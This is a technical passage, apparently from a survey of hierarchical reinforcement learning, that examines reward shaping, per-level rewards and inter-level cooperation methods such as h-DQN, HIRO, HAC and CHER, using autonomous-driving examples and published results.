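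The sum also explains the effect of an ordinary time penalty. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) everywhere. This makes no difference in a task that never ends, but in a subtask that can end, the potential acts as a terminal value. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step corresponds to a potential of 100, so the lower level learns the gentle lane change. A penalty of 0.5 corresponds to 50, and the car stays behind the truck, while a penalty of 2 corresponds to 200, and the car swerves. A designer who adds a time penalty to a manoeuvre is therefore guessing the value of the state that follows it, perhaps without realising it.

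### Potentials that change during training

If Φ(end) comes from the upper level's value estimates, it changes as the upper level learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that, for a flat agent, a changing potential preserves the best policy if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrives there.

A learned potential can still change which policy is best. One published method learned a potential for each state-action pair from arbitrary advice, such as "right and down are good moves" in a gridworld. Its designers believed that starting all the potentials at zero would preserve the original best policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof and showed in experiments that bad advice could leave the agent with a worse policy. They corrected the method, but good advice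 then no longer sped up learning. Their replacement method biases the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and then reduces the bias to zero.

### Shaping inside MAXQ

*Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gao and Toni, 2015) adds reward shaping to MAXQ-0, the version of Dietterich's algorithm without pseudo-rewards. The resulting algorithm, PBRS-MAXQ-0, provably converges under certain conditions. In experiments, it significantly outperformed MAXQ-0 when the potentials came from good heuristics, and it still converged when the heuristics were misleading.

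Wiewiora's result would suggest this pattern, in which a bad potential slows learning but doesn't change the final result. However, convergence alone doesn't remove conflict between levels, because MAXQ converges only to recursive optimality. To remove the conflict, the potentials must favour the right endings and still be counted when a subtask stops.

### Potentials from a simplified model

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) computes the potential from a coarse model of the task instead of a designer's heuristics. In a building, for example, the coarse model might have one state per room and actions such as "go to the next room". The program first solves this small problem, then uses each room's value as the potential for every detailed position in that room when learning the detailed task. The two models don't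 need matching actions, and a designer can stack several models from coarse to fine. At the detailed level, the program learns a single policy for the whole task, so the hierarchy consists of models rather than subtasks.

Cipollone and colleagues keep the potential where an episode stops. Suppose only the goal earns a reward and most early episodes run out of time before reaching it. Under Grześ's rule, failed episodes from the same start have the same return, whether they stopped next to the goal or far from it. Keeping the final potential gives a higher return to episodes that end closer to the goal. It can also change the best policy, so they train two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the second learns from the task reward alone and produces the final policy. As long as the first learner keeps trying every action, the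 second converges to the best policy for the original task, however poor the coarse model is.

Cipollone and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds of four and eight rooms, averaging ten runs. All the methods worked in the four-room world. In the eight-room world, ordinary Q-learning did not converge in a reasonable time. The shaped version reached the best performance, and reached it sooner than Delayed Q-learning, a method with a guarantee on how much experience it needs, even counting the steps spent solving the coarse model. Setting the end potentials to zero in the same world made learning noticeably slower. They also added connections to the coarse model that did not exist in the building, including a false direct route to the goal. This slowed learning, but the method still reached the right policy. They also tested a simulated robot with continuous movement, which had to visit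 two rooms in turn and interact with anyone inside. Shaping from the gridworld model helped a deep learning method there too.

They also bound the loss from acting on the shaped learner's policy instead of the best one:

2N(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)²

Here N is the number of regions in the coarse model, ε measures how differently the two policies move between regions, and ν measures how much the true value varies among the states where one region borders the next. With eight regions and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the bracket is 160,000. No state in these tasks has a value above 1, so the bound is informative only when ε and ν are very small. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore has to come from the experiments.

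The quantity ν points to a difficulty for driving. Rooms that meet at a single doorway have no variation at the border, but a coarse model of the road with one state for "left lane" would give a clear lane and a blocked one the same potential.

### Keeping the task reward and adding a bonus

Shaping starts with a reward and tries not to disturb it. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead which subtasks are worth learning in the first place. In their reward-respecting subtasks, an option collects the task reward at every step and a stopping value z in the state s′ where it stops. Over k steps, it maximises

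E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ⁻¹z(s′) ]

The stopping value is close to the value of continuing the task, with a bonus for some feature of the state, such as being in a hallway:

z(s) = v(s) + (b − w)x(s)

In this formula, v(s) is the current estimate of the state's value for the whole task, x(s) is the strength of the feature, w is the feature's weight in that estimate, and b is a higher weight that the designer sets. The option also learns to stop wherever z is at least as high as the value of continuing.

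The bonus directs the subtask toward reaching a particular kind of state. Without it, the subtask would be nearly the same as the whole task. Sutton and colleagues set b to one of the larger values that w takes over time, so that the agent has the option ready when the feature becomes valuable. For a car, this might mean learning to reach the left lane while still driving well, before traffic makes that lane attractive.

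Sutton and colleagues' first test was a gridworld of two rooms with 72 squares, joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal earned 1, and each step in a grey area between the start and the hallway earned −1. A subtask that rewarded only the shortest path to the hallway led straight through the grey area, while the reward-respecting option went around it. They then gave a planner accurate models of the single moves and of one option, and counted how many calculations it needed to find the value of the start. Compared with using single moves alone, planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option and slower with the shortest-path option, possibly because in each state the planner had to examine an extra choice that was rarely part of a good route.

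Planning eventually found the best policy in every case, because single moves were always available. The conflict between the shortest-path subtask and the task reward therefore only increased computing time. An upper level that had to rely on the option would have incurred the penalties too.

The bonus has to stay in proportion to the task reward, because a much larger bonus can outweigh the task reward even when the subtask includes both. With b = 1 the option avoided the grey area, with b = 10 its behaviour was in between but still helped planning, and with b = 100 it took the shortest path, as if there were no task reward. Setting b = 0.1 gave the fastest start but slowed planning later. The same applies to the lane change. If the open lane is worth 100, the gentle lane change is still best with a bonus of 40 for reaching it, but with a bonus of 50 the lower level learns to swerve.

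In a larger gridworld with four rooms, each move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3. Sutton and colleagues compared four ways of producing options:

- Reward-respecting subtasks, one for each of the four hallways, gave the fastest planning.
- Shortest-path subtasks for the same hallways came second.
- Eigenoptions, which follow the layout of the environment and ignore the task reward, came third.
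- Option-critic, which learns options directly from the task reward without defining any subtasks, came last.

The last result shows that sharing the task reward does not by itself produce useful options. Option-critic appeared to have learned poor behaviour in much of the grid. Planning with single moves alone started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions but ended with a slightly higher estimated value than any of the four, though bias in the estimates may explain the difference. All these experiments used small grids with a separate table entry for each square, and they measured planning speed, not how well an upper and a lower level learn together.

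### Training each subtask with the next one's values

A reward-respecting subtask needs an estimate of the value of the whole remaining task. Erskine and Lehnert (2022), in *Developing cooperative policies for multi-stage reinforcement learning tasks*, instead use only the values of the next subtask. In their example, a robot has to cut a cake. A policy trained only to grasp the knife may take it by the blade, which works for handing it to someone but not for cutting.

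Their method, Cooperative Consecutive Policies, trains one policy for each subtask in a fixed sequence. Each subtask also has a critic, a network that estimates the future reward for that subtask. Policy n then learns to maximise

ηQ̂ₙ + (1 − η)Q̂ₙ₊₁

where Q̂ₙ is its own critic's estimate and Q̂ₙ₊₁ is the next critic's, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each batch of training data. The designer sets the cooperative ratio η. At 1, the policy considers only its own subtask, and at 0 only the next one.

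Erskine and Lehnert tested the method in simulated mazes in which every room has two exits and one leads to a dead end. The reward within a room grows from left to right and takes no account of which exit is the right one. They also tested a robot arm that had to grasp a peg and insert it in a hole, which is possible only if the arm does not hold the peg by its thin part. They compared the method with separate policies that each maximise their own subtask's reward, with a flat policy trained on the combined reward, and with "transition policies", which try to move the agent from where one subtask ends to a good start for the next. The success rates were:

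| Method | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 4 rooms | Peg in hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policies, best ratio | 100% | 62% | 79% | 40% |
| Separate policies | 54% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| Flat policy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Transition policies | 43% | 50% | 40% | not tested |

In the two-room maze, the conflict between levels grew as training continued. The separate policies soon reached a high success rate because at first they often happened to use the farther door, which was the right one. As the first policy improved at its own subtask, it used the nearer door more often, and success on the whole maze fell. The cooperative policies learned about as quickly, and their success rate did not fall. In the peg task, the first of the separate policies earned its reward by hovering close to the peg without grasping it.

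These gains depend heavily on the ratio. Erskine and Lehnert tried nine ratios in each setting and reported the best result, which favors their method because the separate policies had no ratio to tune. The best ratio was 0.1 in the mazes with two and three rooms but 0.9 with four rooms and with the peg. With a ratio of 0.1, their method never succeeded in the four-room maze. With a ratio of 0.5, it succeeded only 5% of the time in the two-room maze, far less often than the separate policies, apparently because the first policy could not settle on either door. Choosing a different ratio for each policy raised success in the three-room maze to 78%, against 54% for a shared ratio in the same comparison.

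Their analysis suggests why no single value of η works everywhere. They derive a ratio at which the blend picks the same action as the plain sum of the two critics' values. This ratio depends on how widely each critic's values range over the available actions. Those ranges change from state to state, but the method keeps η fixed.

The method also accounts for only the next subtask. If that subtask's critic doesn't reflect what the overall task requires, the current policy cannot learn it either. For example, if a car needs to be in the right-hand lane two manoeuvres from now, the next manoeuvre's reward would provide no signal about it.

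## Stopping at an intersection: a separate reward for each level

A designer can also write a separate reward for each level and decide which level to penalise for each event. This raises the question of whether a manoeuvre failed because the upper level chose the wrong one or because the lower level carried out the right one badly.

### Goals and actions in h-DQN

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined two-level control with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of values. Their system, h-DQN, has a meta-controller that picks a goal and a controller that picks actions until it reaches the goal or the episode ends. The meta-controller learns from the task reward f, and the controller learns from a subtask reward r, which it receives for reaching the goal:

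Q₂(s, g) = E[ f₁ + … + f_N + γ max Q₂(s′, g′) ]

Q₁(s, a; g) = E[ r + γ max Q₁(s″, a′; g) ]

Here N is the number of steps the goal stays active, s′ is the state after those N steps, and s″ is the state after a single action. The meta-controller discounts only once per decision, like the upper level in Jin and colleagues' highway system.

Kulkarni and colleagues first tried the idea on a chain of six states, using tables instead of networks. The agent starts in the second state, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. It earns 1 if it has visited the sixth state by then and 0.01 otherwise. A move to the right succeeds half the time. Ordinary Q-learning ended up earning 0.01, while the hierarchical agent, which could choose any state as its goal, averaged about 0.13. An agent that always moved right until it reached the sixth state would average about 0.21.

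The harder test was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player must climb down ladders and cross a room to fetch a key, worth 100 points, and then open a door, worth 300. A standard deep Q-network scored 0 because it almost never reached the key by chance. In h-DQN, the goals were objects on the screen, such as a ladder, the key or a door. The agent learned to fetch the key and open the door, scoring about 400 points per episode.

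One of the test runs shows the credit problem. The meta-controller chose the key, but the controller ran into a skull on the way, which ended the episode. The meta-controller then chose the ladder at the bottom right, the key and the door, and the controller reached all three. The meta-controller's only record of the failed attempt is that it chose the key, it received no reward and the episode ended. The record would be the same if the key had been a worthless goal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the difficulty of telling a wrong goal from failed execution as a limitation of hierarchical methods.

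Kulkarni and colleagues reduced the problem by training the controller first. For about 2.3 million steps, the meta-controller picked goals at random while only the controller learned. Both levels then learned together for another 2 million steps. The controller also adjusted how often it tried random actions according to how often it reached each goal. These measures make failed execution rarer by the time the meta-controller starts learning, but they don't give it any information about which kind of failure has occurred.

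### Two subgoals at a stop line

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Planning*, Qiao, Tyree and colleagues (2019) tried to build that information into the rewards. In their simulated task, a car approaches an intersection behind a random number of vehicles and must stop at the stop line. The upper level chooses between two options, "stop at line" and "follow vehicle", and the lower level chooses how much to accelerate or brake. Both levels choose again at every step, so an option lasts only one step unless the upper level chooses it again.

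The rewards depend on two distances, d_V to the vehicle ahead and d_L to the line. Each has a safe minimum, based on the car's speed v, the other vehicle's speed v_V and the car's maximum braking a:

s_V = max( (v² − v_V²)/2a, d₀ ) and s_L = v²/2a

where d₀ is a fixed minimum gap. If the car is closer to the vehicle than s_V, it incurs an unsafe penalty U_V = exp((s_V − d_V)/s_V). The penalty is zero outside the safe distance, jumps to 1 at its edge and rises to 2.72 at contact. U_L is the same for the line. The other penalties are:

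- J, a constant for each step in which the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) exceeds 1
- C, a constant for hitting the vehicle ahead
- M = v², for reaching the line without stopping

The rewards for both levels also include a shared term, c, which contains a small penalty for each step, a penalty of d_L² if time runs out, and a reward for coming to rest at the line. The reward for stopping is the only positive one, so either level receives it only if the whole task succeeds.

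When "follow vehicle" is the selected option, the three rewards are

option reward = c − U_L − M

action reward = c − J − U_V − C

task reward = c − J − U_V − U_L − C − M

The option reward trains the upper level, and the action reward trains the lower level. The task reward trains a flat policy, which Qiao and colleagues set up for comparison. The upper level is penalized for breaching the subgoal it did not select, because it should have selected that subgoal. The lower level is penalized for breaching the selected subgoal and for jerk. Each penalty therefore goes to exactly one level, and the two levels' rewards add up to the task reward plus c.

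When "stop at line" is selected, U_V moves to the option reward and U_L to the action reward. The equations handle the final penalties less well in this case. The upper level's penalty for hitting the vehicle is v², which is almost nothing at low speed, while the lower level is penalized by the collision constant for reaching the line, even if it stops there perfectly. Presumably C and M should keep their meanings and swap levels, as U_V and U_L do.

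This design needs no pseudo-rewards because the lower level's update includes the value of the next step under whichever option the upper level then prefers. The lower level's value thus includes rewards that arrive after the upper level switches options.

A different conflict remains. Suppose the car is too close to both the vehicle and the line, with U_V = 2.0 and U_L = 1.2. Selecting "follow vehicle" penalizes the upper level by 1.2 and the lower level by 2.0, while selecting "stop at line" reverses the two amounts. Choosing to follow therefore makes the upper level's penalty 0.8 smaller and the lower level's 0.8 larger than choosing to stop. In this case the conflict is useful, because it directs the lower level to the more urgent danger. But if the lower level then follows badly and crashes, the upper level is not penalized directly and only misses the reward for success.

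### Which level is at fault?

Qiao and colleagues also give the reward rule as pseudocode, which assigns the penalties the opposite way from their equations. When a subgoal fails, the pseudocode penalises the upper level if that subgoal was the selected option and the lower level if it was not. The 2020 conference version repeats both the equations and the pseudocode, so the contradiction remains.

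For example, the vehicle ahead drives across the line without waiting, and the car follows it over at 3 metres per second. The unsafe penalty for the line is 2.72 and M is 9, for a total of 11.72. The level that receives this penalty depends on the selected option and on which version of the rule applies:

| Selected option | Penalty under the equations | Penalty under the pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
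| Follow vehicle | Upper level | Lower level |
| Stop at line | Lower level | Upper level |

In the first row, the lower level did what the upper level selected, but the upper level kept selecting "follow vehicle" after the other vehicle had left. The equations penalise that choice. Training with the pseudocode would instead teach the lower level to brake for stop lines while following. This would undermine a stated advantage of the design, because Qiao and colleagues want to reuse the "follow vehicle" policy alone in a car that follows without stopping at the line. In the second row, the upper level was right to choose stopping and the lower level braked too weakly, but the pseudocode would discourage the upper level from choosing to stop.

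The equations are therefore the coherent statement of the rule, and swapping the pseudocode's two branches would make it match them. *Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Naveed, Qiao and Dolan, 2020), a related paper with two of the same authors, supports this reading. It states that the lower level receives a penalty when its trajectory fails to complete the chosen subgoal. But neither version of the stop-line paper establishes which rule the program ran.

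*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) found in experiments that both extremes work poorly when the upper level can set any subgoal. When the upper level received a penalty for every missed subgoal, including those missed because the lower level was trying random actions, it learned to set overly cautious, nearby subgoals. Without these penalties, it set subgoals that the lower level could not reach. The car's upper level has only two fixed subgoals, so it can't make either mistake in quite that form, but under the pseudocode it could learn to avoid whichever option its lower level performs badly.

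### Discounting errors that follow a bad choice

The hybrid reward, as Qiao and colleagues call their split, determines what each level learns from a step. They also changed how often the lower level learns from it. Deep Q-learning stores past steps in a memory and trains on samples from it. Prioritized replay, an existing technique, samples a step more often if the network's value estimate was far from its update target. Qiao and colleagues argue that if the upper level chose wrongly, it hardly matters whether the lower level then succeeded. They therefore subtract the upper level's error from the lower level's priority:

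upper priority = |upper error|

lower priority = |lower error| − |upper error|

The program then subtracts the smallest lower priority from all of them, so that none is negative. A memory of three steps shows the effect, if the chance of sampling is proportional to priority:

| Upper error | Lower error | Lower priority | After the shift | Chance of sampling | Chance without the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
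| 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 40% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 60% | 33% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 11% |

The lower level now trains most on the second step, where the upper level's estimate was nearly right, even though the lower level's own error was larger on the first step.

The method treats a large upper-level error as a sign of a bad choice, but the error is also large when a good option turns out much better than the upper level predicted. Subtracting that error would then reduce the lower level's training on a step that went well. The subtraction also assumes that errors at the two levels are on a similar scale, although the two levels receive different penalties.

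### The 100-case test

Qiao and colleagues compared the trained system with four hand-written rules for choosing the option, averaging over 100 cases:

| Method | Success | Collision | Failed to stop at line | Unsafe penalty | Unsmoothness penalty | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow vehicle | 0% | 18% | 82% | 8.05 | 0.38 | 112 |
| Always stop at line | 11% | 89% | 0% | 6.41 | 0.32 | 53 |
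| Follow if the vehicle is more than a car length nearer than the line | 69% | 31% | 0% | 13.39 | 0.54 | 128 |
| Choose by safe distance | 86% | 14% | 0% | 16.50 | 0.58 | 149 |
| Trained hierarchy | 93% | 0% | 7% | 1.23 | 5.32 | 178 |

The clearest gain was in collisions, which fell from 14 with the best rule to none with the trained car. Overall success rose from 86 to 93, but with this many cases that difference could be due to chance. The trained car also failed in a new way, by running the stop line, which neither of the two best rules ever did.

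The ride was much rougher, with an unsmoothness penalty about nine times that of the best rule and about eight times as high per step. The split rewards may be one cause, because only the lower level is penalized for jerk. The upper level can switch between following and stopping at every step without any direct penalty for the resulting sudden braking. But Qiao and colleagues report neither how often the car switched nor the size of the jerk penalty, which may simply have been too small to matter. For a passenger, the system was safer but less comfortable, and it took longer to stop.

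The best rule, which is the strongest baseline, can't be reproduced from the paper because its condition must be a misprint. As printed, the rule follows the vehicle whenever d_V is greater than d_V − s_V. This is always true, since s_V is never below the fixed minimum gap, so the rule would be identical to "always follow vehicle", which never succeeded.

The rule-based system may also have had a weaker low-level controller. A car that only followed the vehicle ahead still hit it in 18 cases, which suggests that this controller did not reliably keep a safe distance. If so, some of the trained system's advantage came from better braking rather than better choices.

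Separating the two would require a test that replaces one level at a time. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Caselli, Massafra and colleagues ran such a test on a simulated pushing task, using a hierarchy that plans with a learned model. The system succeeded 38.7% of the time with the upper level's own subgoals, and 73.3% of the time when they gave the same lower level subgoals from recorded trajectories, so most of the failures came from the choice of subgoals. A similar analysis in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traced another hierarchical method's failures on long tasks mainly to its upper level. The equivalent test for the car would be to set the correct option by hand at every step and count how many of the seven failures remain. Qiao and colleagues did not run this test, and they don't report which option was active when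 the car ran the line.

### What the ablation leaves open

In an ablation, Qiao and colleagues trained five versions of the system to find out what each addition contributes: one with none of their additions, one with the hybrid reward alone, two that added either the new replay method or an attention layer, and one with everything. The attention layer weights each part of the state according to the selected option, so the car can give more weight to the vehicle ahead while following it and to the line once that vehicle has left. They conclude from the training curves that the hybrid reward works better with the new replay method.

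Those curves show only average reward. The ablation doesn't report success, collision or smoothness figures for the separate versions, so we don't know whether the hybrid reward prevented any collisions. It also doesn't test how the penalties are assigned, because no version follows the rule in the pseudocode and none gives both levels the full task reward. The 100-case comparison doesn't include a flat policy.

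The conference version also adds a hand-written rule that chooses half of the car's exploratory actions during training, while the other half are random. The results table is the same as in the preprint, and the ablation has no version without the rule, so its effect is unknown too.

In the preprint, Qiao and colleagues also describe training in stages, starting with a policy for following and then adding an upper level that chooses between that policy and a simple rule for stopping. Training the levels together avoids the separate stages but brings back non-stationarity. They show training curves for both approaches but don't compare the trained cars.

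### Changing lanes in CARLA

In 2021, Naveed and colleagues published a conference version of their trajectory planner, now called Robust-HRL. It reuses the hybrid reward for lane changes in the CARLA driving simulator. The upper level chooses between changing lanes and staying in lane, which includes waiting for a gap. The lower level then picks one of several points on the road ahead, and a conventional controller steers the car to it. Both learned levels have a memory layer that takes in the last three observations, to cope with noisy sensors.

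The reward terms are penalties for time, closeness to other cars, collisions and excessive waiting, and rewards for progress and success. They include no penalty for jerk, because Naveed and colleagues rely on the conventional controller to keep the ride smooth. The learned rewards therefore leave out comfort, so the levels can't conflict over it as they might at the stop line. Naveed and colleagues don't specify which level receives each penalty, so their paper doesn't help settle the contradiction in the earlier work.

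The simulated traffic was light, moderate or heavy. Other cars reacted to the learner, and some drove fast and left little room. After 2,000 training episodes, Naveed and colleagues tested each method on 200 more:

| Method | Sensor noise | Success | Collision | Left its lane by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that looks for a gap | No | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Flat policy | No | 83.5% | 16.5% | 19.4% |
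| Two-level policy with direct control | No | 88.0% | 12.0% | 15.9% |
| Robust-HRL | No | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Rule that looks for a gap | Yes | 73.0% | 27.0% | 0% |
| Robust-HRL without memory | Yes | 91.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Robust-HRL | Yes | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0% |

Adding a hierarchy to the flat policy raised success by 4.5 points, and the further changes in Robust-HRL raised it by another 9.5. Those changes include the conventional controller, the memory layer and a new exploration schedule as well as the hybrid reward, so the test doesn't show how much the reward contributed. The controller probably explains why the car stopped leaving its lane, since every point it steers to lies in the centre of a lane. Naveed and colleagues did not measure jerk, so the claim of a smoother ride is based on the lane figures and the design.

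Their 2020 preprint comes closer to isolating the effect of the hierarchy, on an easier task with one parked car and two moving ones. With the same conventional controller underneath, a flat policy succeeded in 92% of episodes and a two-level policy in 100%. The two-level policy also had a separate reward for each level. Naveed and colleagues consider this one reason it did better, but they did not test the two-level policy with a shared reward. The hand-written gap-finding rule succeeded in 99% of episodes, so a learned policy had little room to improve on it.

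*Behavior Planning at Urban Intersections through Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Qiao, Schneider and Dolan, 2020) describes a later method from the same research group that had done well on left turns and lane changes. Lu, Fan and Wang tested it on whole CARLA towns with 100 other vehicles in *Action and Trajectory Planning for Urban Autonomous Driving with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It earned less reward than their own hierarchy and could not make any meaningful movement at a roundabout. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its short list of possible actions, since their own system can choose any point within a half-circle ahead of the car. But their system also used a different learning algorithm, and all the methods trained for only 30,000 steps after an initial 10,000 random ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rewards played any part.

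## Smoothing highway traffic: making the upper level share the lower level's losses

The stop-line rewards divide blame between the levels, but they give the upper level no information about what the lower level can currently do. As in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a missed subgoal may have been a bad choice, or the lower level may need more practice. In *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019) address this by training the upper level on a share of the lower level's reward as well as on the task reward. In an August 2020 revision, they tested the method on simulated motorway traffic.

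### Two learners that change each other's task

Kreidieh and colleagues use a design in which a manager sets subgoals and a worker earns reward for reaching them. They compare the pair to two agents that share an environment but have different rewards. Each policy is part of the other's decision problem, so updating one changes what the other has to learn.

Non-stationarity affects the worker as well as the manager, because the worker's targets change. A worker that has practised lane changes at 20 metres per second may later be asked to make them at 30. *S3* (2026), a paper on choosing stable subgoals, describes this non-stationarity at both levels. Klissarov and colleagues extend the point to options, whose policies, rewards, initiation sets and termination conditions depend on one another. For instance, a more skilful lane-change option could safely start from smaller gaps, so its initiation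 set should grow.

The manager's stored records of subgoals, rewards and outcomes go out of date as the worker changes. Discarding them would greatly increase the driving needed for training, because the manager could no longer reuse old data.

One remedy is to train the worker first and then freeze it. Nachum, Lee and colleagues tried this in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, training the worker on random subgoals for 2 million steps. In Ant Gather, where the robot earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb, the frozen worker did better than their own method, which trains both levels together. It did worse in harder navigation tasks, which call for different movements at different stages. A frozen worker can't learn a new movement when it reaches a new part of the environment.

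### Rewriting old subgoals

Nachum and colleagues call their own method HIRO. Every few steps, the manager outputs a subgoal g, which is a desired change in the state. The worker's reward at each step is

−‖s + g − s′‖

the negative of the distance between the target s + g and the state s′ that it reaches. When the manager trains on an old record, HIRO replaces the recorded subgoal with one that would make the present worker likely to repeat the recorded actions. It compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually happened, and eight random changes close to that one. For each candidate, it works out which actions the present worker would take and adds up the squared differences from the recorded actions. The candidate with the smallest total becomes the new label.

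Suppose the manager, early in training, set a subgoal of moving 3.5 metres left and the worker moved only 1 metre. The current worker would take the same actions if its subgoal were about 1 metre. HIRO therefore stores the old reward and outcome under a 1-metre subgoal.

In ten runs of 10 million steps each, HIRO's best policies reached the end of a maze 99% of the time. They succeeded 92% of the time when the ant had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and cross over it. A flat policy made almost no progress. Without relabelling, the hierarchy did quite well on the easier tasks but did clearly worse than full HIRO on the two with blocks.

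*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* instead introduces Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which trains the manager as if the worker were already perfect. If the manager sets state A as the subgoal and the worker ends up in state B, HAC stores B as the subgoal. A perfect worker would have reached B if given that subgoal, so the record stays valid however much the real worker changes. HIRO can label the same event differently. If the current worker overshoots, moving 1 metre when the subgoal is 0.8 metres, HIRO stores 0.8 and HAC stores 1.

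HAC also stores copies of its records with the final goal replaced by a state that the agent reached. Every attempt then supplies at least one example of success, which helps when the real goal is hard to reach by chance. But all these records contain only subgoals that the worker reached, so the manager would never learn from them that some subgoals are too far away. HAC therefore tests a fraction of the subgoals. During a test, the worker acts without random exploration, and if it misses, the manager receives a penalty of −H, where H is the maximum number of steps the worker may take. Penalising only these misses discourages unreachable subgoals without making the manager overcautious, as penalising every miss would.

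HAC's substitution works only if the manager's reward doesn't depend on the path the worker takes. HAC meets this condition by giving the manager −1 for each subgoal until it reaches the goal, and 0 once it does. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) points out that most rewards don't meet it, since two workers may reach the same place after collecting rewards of 1 and 10. Likewise, a gentle lane change and a swerve end in the same place but earn different task rewards.

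HIRO keeps the reward that the worker actually collected, so it can handle comfort. Its weakness, according to the same paper, is that relabelling teaches the manager about a different subgoal from the one it set. In the example above, the manager learns what a 1-metre move is worth, but learns nothing from that record about the 3.5 metres it asked for.

*S3* argues that hindsight methods treat only the symptoms, because they train the manager against a worker that only appears stationary. HIRO's relabelling gives the manager no direct incentive to prefer subgoals that its worker can reach, and HAC provides one only through its occasional tests.

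### Adding the worker's return to the manager's objective

The method of Kreidieh and colleagues, CHER, builds that preference into the manager's objective. Write η_m for the manager's expected return, which comes from the task reward, and η_w for the worker's expected return, which comes from reaching subgoals. The worker still maximises η_w, but the manager now maximises

η_m + λη_w

where λ is a weight that the designer sets. With λ = 0, this is the standard hierarchy.

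To use the second part, the training program has to know how the worker's return would change if the manager shifted its subgoal slightly. The subgoal is the output of the manager's network and an input to the worker's, so the program can trace the effect back through the worker, through the subgoal and into the manager's parameters θ. Start from the Bellman equation for the worker's value and differentiate both sides with respect to θ. The value of the next state depends on the next target, which also depends on θ, so the same expression appears again one step later, and substituting it repeatedly gives a sum over all the steps. With g = π_m(s) for the manager's subgoal and a = π_w(s, g) for the worker's action, the full gradient is

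E[ ∇θ g · ∇g Q_m(s, g) ] + λE[ ∇θ g · ( ∇g r_w(s, g, a) + ∇g π_w(s, g) · ∇a Q_w(s, g, a) ) ]

Every part begins with ∇θ g, the effect of the manager's parameters on the subgoal. The rest consists of three terms:

- ∇g Q_m is the usual signal. It shows which way to shift the subgoal to increase the task return that the manager's critic predicts.
- ∇g r_w shows how the worker's immediate reward would change if the target moved but the worker's action stayed the same. If the target is 3.5 metres to the left and the car is heading for a point 1 metre to the left, this term pulls the target towards the car's actual path.
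- ∇g π_w · ∇a Q_w covers the worker's response. A different subgoal leads to a different action, and the worker's critic estimates how that action would affect the worker's later rewards.

HAC's penalty for a missed subgoal is the same whether the worker missed by a little or a lot. CHER's gradient also has a direction, so the manager can learn how to change the subgoal, and it learns this on every training step instead of only during tests.

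### Stop-and-go waves on a single lane

Dense traffic often moves in waves, with cars braking nearly to a halt and then speeding up again for no visible reason. A few automated cars that hold a steadier speed can damp the waves for everyone behind them. In the single-lane highway task, a congested stretch downstream keeps producing new waves. The simulation first runs for 10 minutes so that the waves can form. The controller then acts for 30 minutes, making a decision every 1.2 seconds. One central policy controls all the automated cars, so the worker sets the accelerations of the whole fleet. The weight λ is 0.02.

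Kreidieh and colleagues report the highest return that each method reached, averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds:

| Task | Standard hierarchy | CHER |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lane highway | 3852 ± 200 | 4546 ± 431 |
| Ant Gather | 3.04 ± 0.54 | 4.10 ± 0.18 |

The gains are 18% on the highway and 35% in Ant Gather. In both tasks, CHER learned more slowly than the standard hierarchy at first but overtook it later. On the highway, the automated cars trained with CHER visibly smoothed the traffic, whereas neither the flat policy nor the standard hierarchy made it much faster.

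The highway result is strong evidence if the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, because the gap is then about 4.6 times its standard error. If they are already standard errors, the ratio is only about 1.5, and chance could explain the gap. Highway runs varied more with CHER than without it, whereas Ant Gather runs varied less.

CHER's advantage was largest on difficult tasks. When an ant in a maze only had to walk straight ahead, CHER did about as well as the standard hierarchy. For harder destinations, it converged several hundred thousand steps sooner than the standard hierarchy. That was about as quick as HIRO, with less computing time. When a two-legged robot played football, CHER needed half as many steps as HIRO, and HAC never solved the task. Adding CHER's gradient to HAC improved HAC's results in Ant Gather, but not to the level of CHER alone.

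Kreidieh and colleagues also measured how much the worker's behaviour changed during training and found smaller changes with CHER. This suggests that the manager faced a more stable problem. They support the idea with a bound on d, the largest change between two training updates in the probabilities of where a subgoal leads:

d ≤ √(2kε) · (b√c / f)²ᵏ

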